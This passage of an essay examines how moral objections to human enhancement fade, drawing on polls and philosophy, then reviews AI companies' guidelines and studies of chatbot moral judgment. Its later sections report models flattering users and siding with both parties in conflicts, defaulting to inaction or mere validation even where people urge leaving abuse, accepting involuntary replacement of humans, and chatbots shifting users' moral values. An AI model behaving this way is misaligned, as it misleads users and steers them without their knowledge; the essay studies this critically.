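To measure this advantage, researchers ask people to answer a moral question and then tick the arguments that could support each side. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) did this with 568 Americans and 98 questions in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which arguments fit which opinion, even when they disagreed about the opinion.

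In 2019 the team reported a first large test, on 44 years of American polls. Positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness gained popularity faster, among conservatives as well as liberals. Because it is easier to explain a past trend than to predict a new one, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published forecasts before the next national survey came out. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 questions, compared with about 50% for guessing, but explained only 13% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This rose to 39% when the researchers left out 14 questions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, but they decided to do that afterwards.

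*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test, which used surveys on 33 issues from 94 societies. The correlation between a position's advantage in arguments and its growth in popularity was 0.63, so the advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation in growth. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew the fastest. In an average decade, the odds that a person accepted it rose by a factor of 1.9, enough to take acceptance from 30% to 45%.

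Some of the theory's predictions were also clearly wrong. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although harm, fairness and liberty arguments favoured it. The researchers suggest that rising immigration gave people new practical worries, which the theory doesn't account for. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the arguments were clearly against it, and the researchers say less about this case.

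An experiment supports the assumption about persuasion. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* reports that 375 Americans took positions on nine issues and then read short arguments. Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while those from loyalty and authority moved only conservatives. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* explains that the experiment covered so many issues because the researchers expected a brief argument to have only a small effect.

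A more serious doubt is whether people mean the arguments they give. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports research in which people often talked about harm strategically when they debated abortion, sex work or women's clothing. If people choose whichever argument sounds respectable, the popular side may gain harm arguments because it is winning. The forecasts partly address this doubt, because the researchers measured most of the arguments before opinions changed.

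The theory can explain moral change without new facts or arguments. The blog post *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* similarly observes that the arguments people now cite for their moral views are much like ones known long before. In statistics, by contrast, a new test visibly changes what researchers do. Many moral changes happened without new facts or arguments, but not all of them did. Research on heredity, for example, helped to discredit eugenics.

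### What the theory predicts for enhancement

The following table sorts the main objections to enhancement by the kind of argument each one uses. The sorting is based on judgment, because nobody seems to have measured which arguments people think apply to enhancement.

| Objection | Kind of argument | Likely future if the theory is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It may injure the child | Harm | Lasts as long as the risk |
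| The rich will buy an unfair lead | Fairness | Lasts |
| It threatens equal rights | Fairness | Lasts |
| A child cannot answer her designers | Liberty | Lasts, though parents can appeal to liberty too |
| It shows a drive to mastery, or is unnatural | Mostly purity | Fades |
| It is repugnant | Purity | Fades |
| It destroys embryos | Harm if an embryo is a person, otherwise purity | Changes slowly, as with abortion |

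The theory is about whether people accept a practice, so we must also consider the arguments for each enhancement. An adult who takes a memory drug can appeal to her own liberty, and any harm would be mainly to her, so approval of such drugs should grow. Embryo editing has harm, fairness and liberty arguments on both sides, so opinion may move slowly or hardly at all.

Opponents could try to strengthen their case by restating repugnance as a worry about harm. But Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that people are "kind of stuck with the arguments that fit" their position. For example, opponents would struggle to persuade many people that a safe pill was cruel.

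On this account, the objections most likely to fade are the ones that evidence can't test, such as Sandel's. If his objection disappears, it may be because half the population never responded to arguments of that kind. Whether this would be progress depends on whether such arguments ever give us a real reason, and the theory is compatible with either answer.

### A quarter of a century of polls on cloning

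Human cloning is a useful test of the idea that objections always fade. In Gallup's annual survey, the share of Americans who called it morally acceptable rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018. By 2026 it had fallen to 9%, and 86% called human cloning morally wrong. If the earlier trend had continued in a straight line, about 20% would have accepted it by then. Acceptance of animal cloning reached a record 40% in 2018, a few months after Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, but fell to a record low of 27% in 2026.

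If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the difference between 7% and 9% could easily be chance, but the fall from 16% to 9% is unlikely to be. Young people reaching adulthood can't explain much of that fall either. They replace only about an eighth of American adults in eight years, so even if none of them accepted cloning, acceptance would have dropped only about two points.

Objections evidently don't fade with time alone. But nobody is known to have cloned a human being, so people have had no healthy clone to reassure them and no new practice to get used to. The same was true of IVF before Louise Brown was born. Animal cloning is a somewhat better test, since companies already clone pets, though few people have met a cloned animal. Lack of discussion may be another reason opinion hasn't changed. Strimling also told Nautilus that good arguments can't change opinion unless people are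 discussing the issue, and few people have discussed cloning much since the early 2000s.

Other practices in the survey have become less acceptable. Approval of medical testing on animals fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025, according to the Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*, and the Miami Herald gives 45% for 2026. Approval of the death penalty fell from 71% in 2006 to 52% in the latest poll, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). Approval peaked in 2006, so starting from that year makes the fall look as large as possible. People usually object to both practices because of the harm they do, so Strimling and colleagues would expect these objections to grow.

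Objections that have faded can return. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reports that acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83% in a year. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022 but has since fallen to 62%. Most of the practices surveyed are still more accepted than they were 25 years ago, but Gallup says the trend has largely levelled off or reversed in recent years.

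### How much fading can show

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an objection's fading should change our belief that it was mistaken. Suppose we start out thinking the objection is as likely to be mistaken as sound, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of mistaken objections eventually fade and 50% of sound ones do. If the objection fades, we multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5, which gives 1.6 to 1. The chance that it was mistaken is then 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

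That is a small change from 50%. If sound objections faded as often as mistaken ones, the odds would stay at 1 to 1, and fading would not be evidence of whether an objection was mistaken.

We can better judge whether an objection was mistaken if we know why it faded. Imagine 100 mistaken objections and 100 sound ones, with the same overall rates of fading as before. We invented the breakdown by cause of the objections that faded in each group.

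| What happened | Mistaken objections | Sound objections | Chance that such an objection was mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faded because of evidence against it | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Faded for some other reason | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Did not fade | 20 | 50 | 29% |

A few sound objections appear in the top row because evidence can mislead people. With these numbers, an objection that people dropped because of evidence was probably wrong, while one that faded because they got used to the enhancement was about as likely to be right as wrong. The objections that survived were fairly likely to be sound. In practice, we shouldn't rely much on survival, because mistaken moral views can be very hard to change. According to an article from SPSP, a society of psychologists, people who hold an opinion for moral reasons are less likely to change it, even after seeing compelling arguments against it.

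A person deciding about enhancement today has even less evidence, because she has only a forecast that the objection will fade. If the forecast rests on people's ability to get used to almost anything, it applies equally to sound and mistaken objections, so it gives her no reason to think this one is mistaken. She would learn more from a forecast that a particular trial will show an enhancement drug to be safe, but then her confidence would rest on whatever evidence already points to that result.

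### The trouble with famous examples

The 80% and 50% in this calculation are also invented, and nobody knows the true rates. People tend to estimate them from famous cases, such as IVF, and those are a poor sample.

Suppose that out of our 200 objections, 80 mistaken ones and 50 sound ones have faded. A foolish objection that everyone has abandoned makes a better story than a sound one that people forgot, so perhaps half of the mistaken ones become famous but only a fifth of the sound ones. The famous cases then include 40 mistaken objections and 10 sound ones. Someone who had read all the histories would conclude that 80% of faded objections were mistaken, when the true figure is 62%.

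Opponents of enhancement have their own examples, such as forced sterilisation and lobotomy, which are famous because the critics were right. Objections that stopped a practice before it began are missing from either side's list. If people had been so worried about giving oestrogen to tall girls that no doctor tried it, we would have no cases of infertility to show they were right, and historians might now call their worry hysteria.

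We judge which old objections were mistaken by the moral views we hold now. If a sound objection faded because people got used to the practice, we are among those people. We will probably count the objection as a mistake, and then cite it as evidence that faded objections are mistaken.

A fairer study would begin with a list of objections drawn up at the time and follow each one. LeRoy Walters's 1979 ranking of twelve issues in the IVF debate could be one such list, because Walters could not have known how each issue would turn out. Researchers would also need lists for technologies that failed or were forgotten.

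### Being glad you did it

Future endorsement may matter even if it doesn't prove the objectors wrong. People who know they will later approve of a choice often treat that as a reason to make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when they should.

Expecting to be glad of a choice is often a good reason to make it. Harman, deciding between working on a paper and going to a film, once concluded that working was the right choice because she would be glad of it the next day. But Harman also considers parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse, the child will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships and interests owe a lot to deafness. The parents will be glad they refused, because they will love that person and won't wish for someone very different. Harman thinks it would still be wrong to conclude that they should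 refuse.

Harman thinks the parents' later gladness is entirely reasonable. A woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish her child away. Her preference is reasonable because she loves that particular child. She did not have this reason before she conceived, because there was no such child to love.

Harman therefore rejects the principle that we should prefer something now if we reasonably expect to prefer it later and won't be worse informed or worse at judging then. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because we always judge beliefs by whether they are true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what we can reasonably prefer changes with the people we love and the people we become.

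The mistake is easy to see when we would be glad of either choice. If the girl of fourteen waits, she will love the child she has at twenty-five and be glad she waited. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely manage and who knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad, because she will love it. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, because nobody feels passionate about having been prudent, but she still shouldn't have the child.

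Some readers will reject Harman's claim that it is worse to be deaf, as many deaf people do. But the argument against the principle requires only that the parents' future gladness does not oblige them to prefer deafness now.

Parents who edit an embryo for a better memory are in much the same position. They will love the daughter they get and be glad they edited, but if they had left the embryo alone, they would have loved that daughter too and been glad of that choice. After two generations of editing, nearly everyone might endorse it, because wishing it had never happened would mean wishing away the people they love, and perhaps themselves. Their approval would be sincere and reasonable, but it would be almost no evidence about whether we should start.

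Harman still thinks expecting to be glad of a choice is a reason to believe it is right, unless something defeats that reason. That reason can fail because the gladness would be unreasonable, because it would come from misleading evidence or from love for someone, or because the person could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. None of these problems need apply to a student who expects to be glad she took a concentration drug because it helped her finish her degree. She already wants the degree, so her gladness would reflect a benefit she can recognise now.

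### Choosing for someone with other values

Ignoring future values altogether would be a mistake. A man of twenty who doesn't care about his health at seventy still has a reason not to smoke. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer accepts that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now, though not as widely as Derek Parfit supposed.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that when a choice may change what you value, you should score each option by a weighted average of how your past, present and future selves would value it. For example, a woman is considering a brain implant, and she now values life with it at 4 and life without it at 6. If she has the implant, she will come to value life with it at 9, but if she refuses, her values will stay the same. If we leave out her past selves for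 simplicity and weight her present and future selves equally, the implant scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and refusing scores 6, so by this method she should have it. If she gives her future self less than 40% of the weight, she should refuse.

Adding together the ratings of a person's present and later selves has the advantage that neither self automatically wins. But the sum would also favour an implant that did nothing except make people delighted to have one. Pettigrew allows a person to give some selves more weight than others, so she could give very little to a self whose delight the implant had produced. The result then depends mostly on the weights, and someone who already dislikes the implant has a reason to give that later self little weight. It is also hard to know whether a rating of 9 from her after she has changed a great deal would mean the same as a 9 from her now.

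### When technology changes the standard

New technology can also change the standards by which people judge it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues call this techno-moral change. In a 2009 study, Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink explored it with an imagined anti-obesity pill. If such a pill were cheap and safe, people might stop seeing obesity as a failure of self-control, or they might start blaming anyone who declined to take it. Either way, they would judge the pill by different standards from those they held before it existed.

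The definition of death has already changed in this way. Doctors used to consider people dead when their hearts and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a body breathing after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. One reason it gave was that the old definition caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Taking a beating heart from a patient, which would once clearly have been killing, became an accepted way to save someone else.

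The shift to defining death by the brain rather than the heart has two plausible explanations. Ventilators may have helped people see that the brain had always been what mattered, and that the heartbeat was only a convenient sign of life. Or society may have changed its idea of death because surgeons needed organs. Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't tell how much each contributed from the fact that most people now accept the new definition.

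Swierstra and Arie Rip noticed in 2007 that in debates about new technologies, enthusiasts often say that people will get used to the technology, as they always have, and critics agree but call it moral corruption. Neither side can win by appealing to the standards of one period. If we judged embryo editing only by present standards, we would be assuming that we have nothing to learn from using it. But the standards of people who grew up with it can't settle the question alone either, because almost any technology would pass if it reshaped people's values enough.

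### Can enhanced people judge enhancement?

Some enhanced people might be better judges than we are. John Stuart Mill argued that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. An adult who has taken a memory drug for ten years knows what life is like with and without it, while her critics know only life without it. If the drug also helps her follow long arguments and remember the evidence, she may understand the objections better than the people who make them. We don't usually dismiss educated people's belief in education just because they got that belief from their education.

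The comparison with education has limits, because students also learn how to criticise their teachers, while an enhancement that made people placid would make them less likely to complain. Lobotomy is the extreme case, since a patient who had lost all initiative was a poor judge of whether the operation had harmed him. Someone whose parents edited her genes before birth has a different disadvantage, because she has known only the enhanced condition. She is no better placed to compare the two conditions than a person who has known only the ordinary one.

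Complaints from enhanced people would be more informative than their approval. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of people approve of their parents' genetic edits when the edits were good for them, and 80% approve when the edits were bad for them, because most people are attached to who they are. If we initially thought an edit was equally likely to be good or bad, one person's approval would raise the chance that it was good from 50% to only 53%, while a complaint would raise the chance that it was bad from 50% to 67%. That 42% of the tall girls who took oestrogen were dissatisfied is therefore much stronger evidence against that treatment than 42% approval of some other treatment would be in its favour.

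What an enhancement changes also matters. Better hearing doesn't obviously make a person value hearing more than it deserves, but a drug that increases ambition will probably make people think better of ambition. Approval is stronger evidence when people can reverse the enhancement. If users of a memory drug stopped taking it for six months, returned to their old memories and priorities, and still wanted to resume it, we could be fairly confident that the drug was not producing their approval. People cannot yet do the same with a gene edited before they were born.

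## How current AI systems treat moral objections

Someone who asks an AI system about embryo screening or memory drugs will probably be using a general-purpose chatbot. Its answer depends partly on how its developer wants it to handle moral disagreement, and partly on habits it acquired in training, which may not match what the developer wants. Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines describing how they want their models to behave. Researchers have measured some of the models' actual habits, though mostly in models that are now at least a year old.

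### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how it wants them to act and why. According to the constitution, Claude should approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual questions. It should keep some confidence in several moral theories instead of adopting one, and adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. An intuition can therefore count as evidence before anyone has justified it, though a good argument may overturn it. This is close to the milder form of Kass's claim, that repugnance is a reason to investigate.

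Anthropic also says Claude should suspect any argument that leads it to reject a value nearly everyone shares, such as opposition to murder or torture. This rule gives little protection to objections to enhancement because people are too divided about them, as the survey by Renner and colleagues showed for germline editing.

On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral words and not volunteer an opinion. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the facts plainly even if they are unwelcome. Claude should also respect choices it would not make itself. When an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only them, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards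 their autonomy.

A commentary in Lawfare describes Claude's constitution as strongly Western and liberal, because its core values include privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing. That seems fair, and it affects which objections Claude will easily recognise. Habermas's objection fits these values well because it concerns a child's self-determination. Sandel wants to protect the practice of accepting children as they come, and an advisor that looked only for harm to individuals could miss his point. But Anthropic also asks Claude to take seriously the perspective of people who would object, so Claude should at least report Sandel's view in terms he would accept.

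### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

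OpenAI lets its GPT model take a side when someone asks it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that GPT should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had already encouraged thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

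Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec bear directly on enhancement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, presumably including a future child, and following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms probably govern how GPT does its work. If so, they don't require it to share the public's disapproval of designer babies.

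None of the five values concerns whether a moral intuition is evidence. OpenAI gives a reason for staying out of such questions in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for a company not to impose its moral views on hundreds of millions of people, but it is less helpful to a model when a user asks how seriously to take someone else's moral views.

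One OpenAI passage bears on objections that may fade. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or "what future society should choose". GPT may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help the user reflect. Even if it expects that reflection to lead to a particular choice, it should wait for the user to make it.

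Under this rule, a model that predicts most people will approve of embryo editing by 2060 cannot discount present objections as if that approval had already been given. It can still mention the forecast, as long as it lets the user decide how much weight to give it. The rule also prevents a model from quietly steering people away from enhancement based on its own judgment that society would be better off without it.

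Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, which relies on rules of action, and Anthropic, which relies on character and virtue. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Such examples are little help with enhancement, which raises many hard cases.

### One question for both models

Suppose a couple going through IVF ask whether to pay for a test that ranks their embryos by predicted intelligence. The answers that follow are inferences from the two companies' documents, and either model might answer differently in practice.

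Claude would probably begin with the facts, including that committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine have concluded that such screening is unproven. It has no reason to be reticent about this, because it is a matter of evidence. It would then set out the main moral objections and the replies to them, avoiding loaded terms such as "designer baby". It would not volunteer a verdict, and it might decline to give one if the couple asked, because this dispute resembles and partly overlaps with the one over abortion. Claude's leaning towards autonomy would support the couple's choice less than it would support an adult's choice to take a pill, because the couple's choice also concerns a child.

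GPT would probably give a similar overview, but it would be freer to answer if the couple then asked what they should do. It might also help them reflect by asking how they would feel if the child they had chosen turned out to be ordinary at school. That question raises Sandel's worry without requiring them to accept his theory.

The answer could also depend on who set up the chatbot. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A fertility clinic that built its own assistant on GPT could presumably tell it to discuss only prices, procedures and medical risks, and the couple might then never hear a moral objection unless they raised it. OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) defended giving developers broad latitude by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose business. This works when customers notice what they are missing, but a couple who have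 never heard of Habermas won't notice that the assistant has left out his objections.

Both companies mostly specify how a model should discuss an objection, and largely leave the model to decide how far the objection should change its recommendation. Lawfare's commentary similarly criticizes the constitution for giving Claude little help in weighing competing considerations. Habits acquired in training could therefore strongly affect a model's recommendations. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

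### Care, fairness and the frozen chicken

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity, which Strimling and colleagues call purity. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used the theory to compare 21 models from six developers with a national sample of Americans.

The test consists of 116 one-sentence stories, in most of which someone breaks one kind of moral rule. In a story about care, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway. In one about sanctity, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Each model rated how wrong the act was from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), usually ten times per story. Kirgis then compared the averages with human ratings from a 2015 study by other researchers.

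On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than smaller ones. Kirgis describes this as a move towards care, fairness and liberty and away from foundations like loyalty and authority, but does not name sanctity. So the evidence that models rate violations of sanctity less severely than people do is stronger than the evidence that this gap grows in larger, more capable models.

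If these ratings carry over to advice, a model would take objections about injury, unfairness and a child's freedom more seriously than the public does. These include Fukuyama's fear for equal rights, though he puts it in terms of dignity. The model would probably give less weight to objections that enhancement is repugnant or unnatural, or that it violates a kind of dignity unrelated to anyone's welfare or rights.

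A model with these leanings would give less weight to roughly the same objections that Strimling and colleagues' theory predicts will fade. This match wouldn't show that the model is right, because the theory explains which arguments spread, and an argument can spread without being right. The model may also just have learned from a great deal of text in which people argue about harm and fairness, without any foresight about where moral opinion is heading.

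A model's low rating for the frozen chicken story is only a rough guide to the weight it would give objections to selecting embryos, because someone can find the story harmless and still think parents should not choose their children's talents. The human ratings were also about ten years old when Kirgis used them, so some of the gap may exist because Americans had changed their minds. A new survey of people could check this.

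The models' ratings for sanctity may even overstate their concern for purity. Models that judged care violations severely also tended to judge sanctity violations severely, which the theory does not predict. Kirgis suspects this is because all the developers train their models to avoid toxic content. A model might therefore condemn the man with the chicken because the story is crude, and that reaction would not lead it to give more weight to a politely worded objection based on dignity.

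Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the main differences among models was how they traded off sanctity against fairness and liberty. Two friends who asked different chatbots about a memory drug could get quite different answers about whether it matters that the drug is unnatural.

A model can have a moral concept and still give it a low rating. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal activity of 14 open models. For each moral foundation, the researchers recorded a model's activity on stories about that foundation and subtracted its average activity on other stories. The result was a direction in the model's internal state that represented the foundation. Sanctity had its own direction, separate from care, and pushing the model's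 activity along such a direction shifted its moral judgments in the expected way.

The models already made these distinctions before developers trained them to follow instructions, and that training changed only some of them. A model that gives repugnance little weight can therefore probably still explain it well to a user who asks. The advice is more likely to go wrong when the user doesn't ask and the model has to decide whether the objection is worth mentioning.

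### Little evidence on enhancement itself

Nobody seems to have directly measured how AI models judge human enhancement, embryo selection or gene editing.

The closest recent test is *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, November 2026), which asked models about the long-term future. The models were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the change was not voluntary. They also generally accepted people giving up decisions to AI systems if the welfare gains were large enough, though the size of the gain required varied between models. They rejected bargains with rogue AIs.

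A model that can accept the replacement of humanity for the sake of welfare is unlikely to object strongly to a gene edit that improves memory. Accepting replacement fits the low ratings for sanctity but fits less well with the high ratings for liberty, because an involuntary replacement would override everyone's choices. Gundlach, who calls the work exploratory, has not yet tested how much the answers depend on wording. The work took about two weeks and cost less than $20 to run. People also say odd things about the distant future but give friends conventional advice, and models may do the same.

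### A pull towards doing nothing

If models gave little weight to purity, that alone might make their advice on enhancement fairly permissive. But they also tend to advise against acting, which would make that advice more cautious.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models from 2024 or earlier with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias than the people did in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, usually endorsing inaction over action.

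The researchers found the same bias in a second study with 474 people and in a third, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded.

Two questions about a memory drug show how these biases can combine or conflict.

| Question | What "no" recommends | Omission bias favours | Bias towards "no" favours |
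| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should I start taking it? | Not starting | Not starting | Not starting |
| Should I stay off it? | Starting | Not starting | Starting |

Asking both questions lets a researcher separate omission bias from the effect of wording. Suppose the case for the drug is evenly balanced, and a model recommends starting it in 30% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second. The average is 40%, so omission bias accounts for the shortfall of 10 percentage points from 50%. The wording moves the result 10 points below or above that average. People usually ask the first question, in which both biases count against the drug.

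An advisor with omission bias would be as reluctant to recommend an enhancement nobody objected to, such as a new vaccine, as a controversial one, and good objections would not make it more cautious. It may still seem to respect objections to enhancement, because it recommends what the objectors want. But it might also tell a student who already takes a stimulant not to stop. The altruism that Cheung and colleagues found, by contrast, does respond to an objection. An altruistic advisor would be slower to recommend growth hormone to a healthy boy whose extra height would come at his classmates' expense.

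Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Developers may therefore be able to reduce them, and newer models may differ. Researchers still considered the problem worth solving in 2026, when *OMIT the Action* offered models a way to check themselves for omission bias. Sometimes, though, developers want inaction. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to default to inaction if two of the highest-level rules conflicted. Those rules mostly concern catastrophic, dangerous or illegal acts, so an ordinary question about a memory drug would rarely involve them.

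*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found a similar reluctance in relationship advice. It compared the advice of four inexpensive models on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum with the most popular human reply to each. The models often identified the same warning signs as the people did, but they mostly offered sympathy and suggested better communication, while the people told the poster to leave, confront the partner or refuse. The ratio of language urging action to language validating feelings was about five to one in the human replies and roughly one to four in the models' replies.

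In 153 of the posts, at least 70% of the human comments favoured leaving, often because of abuse or a threat to someone's safety. On these posts, the models still recommended leaving about half as often as people did. The difference between human and model advice grew with agreement among the commenters, from 0.17 in posts where at least half of them favoured leaving to 0.34 in posts where at least 80% did. Van Nuenen takes this as evidence that the models' caution doesn't come from uncertainty about the situation. But the difference would grow to some extent even if models always recommended leaving exactly half as often as people, because it would equal half the human rate and so rise with it.

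The human standard is also extreme, as van Nuenen points out, because the forum's voting system rewards blunt and confident replies. There could also be good reasons for caution when a model has only one partner's account, so this is not omission bias in the strict sense. Still, a model that treats enhancement in the same way would mention the objections, tell the couple that their mixed feelings are understandable and suggest that they talk to a genetic counsellor. The objections would have no clear effect on its recommendation.

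### Agreeing with whoever asks

A model can also give an objection more or less weight depending on who is asking. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisors did, even when the user had clearly behaved badly. The study also presented each side of moral conflicts separately. In 48% of the conflicts, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

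The model supports both sides in 48% of conflicts. If we generously assume that it supports only the person in the right in the other 52%, then it always supports people who are right and supports people who are wrong 48% of the time. For a user who is as likely to be right as wrong before asking, the model's support raises the chance of being right from 50% to 1/1.48, or about 68%. That is some evidence, but much less than most people would expect from an advisor who seems to have thought the matter through.

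Nobody took sides about enhancement in these tests, but models could match their answers to users' views on that subject too. If a woman says that embryo screening horrifies her, a model may tell her that her instinct reflects something important about parenthood. If her sister has already paid for the test, the model may tell her that she is a caring parent using the best information available. Each could reasonably conclude that the model had weighed the objection, when it had only adapted its answer to her view.

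Yu and colleagues mention earlier research in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity. They also mention gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of particular cases. A model could therefore agree with a religious user that human dignity matters and then ignore dignity when comparing two embryos.

Both companies tell their models not to flatter people. OpenAI now also wants GPT to use past conversations and memories to understand what a user prefers, which makes flattery harder to avoid. If a model has stored a user's enthusiasm for brain implants, it could use that to answer in more technical detail, or it could leave out the objections the user finds tiresome without saying so.

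AI advisors should adjust their answers somewhat to the user, because users face different reactions from family and friends, and because their own values should count when the choice affects mainly them. But whether parents can love a child as much after choosing its genes doesn't depend on who is asking, and neither does the quality of Sandel's argument. A researcher could test for sycophancy by giving a model the same question about an enhancement from a user who dislikes it and a user who is keen on it, then comparing how strong the objections are made out to be in each answer.

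## What widely used AI advisors may do to moral opinion

A doctor who brushes aside a couple's doubts about embryo screening influences only that couple, but a chatbot that does the same in millions of conversations could influence public opinion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week.

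If AI advisors keep repeating people's current objections to human enhancement, they may entrench those objections. People may then go on objecting to a safe memory drug long after anyone has a good reason to. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which the values of one period become so entrenched that correcting them later is slow or impossible.

Advisors that discount objections create the opposite danger. If they play down an objection because they expect it to fade, people will hear it less often and take it less seriously, so it may fade because of the advisors. Current models could push opinion either way, since they give little weight to purity but also tend to advise against acting.

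### Conversations that change moral views

Both dangers depend on whether AI advice changes people's moral views for more than a few minutes. Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), using two chatbots built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They told one to reason from moral rules and the other to favour whatever did the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, in about 49 exchanges each, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

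In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better result overall, and in the other half it wouldn't. This let the researchers score two tendencies separately. A person's outcome score is the share of harmful acts they reject when the harm wouldn't improve the overall result, minus the share they reject when it would. Their rule score is the share they reject when the harm would improve the result, divided by one minus the outcome score. Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts that wouldn't improve the result and 50% of those that would has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

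Each chatbot raised the matching score and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Even the smallest difference is considerable, since the average person in one group scored higher than about 70% of the other group. However, the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may just have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot.

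In the second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as legalising euthanasia and making organ donation compulsory, after talking to one of the chatbots or to neither. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and that this made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. The other chatbot's effect on people's concern for outcomes did not carry over to the policies.

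Lyu and colleagues link the result to omission bias and status quo bias, because voting for a new policy is an action and keeping the old one isn't. They may be right, but most of the policies would allow killing or force people to do something, and someone who cares about moral rules might oppose them even if they were already law. They could have separated the two explanations by asking some participants whether to repeal the same policies. If status quo bias is the explanation, an advisor that reasons from rules could make people warier of legalising embryo editing without mentioning the subject.

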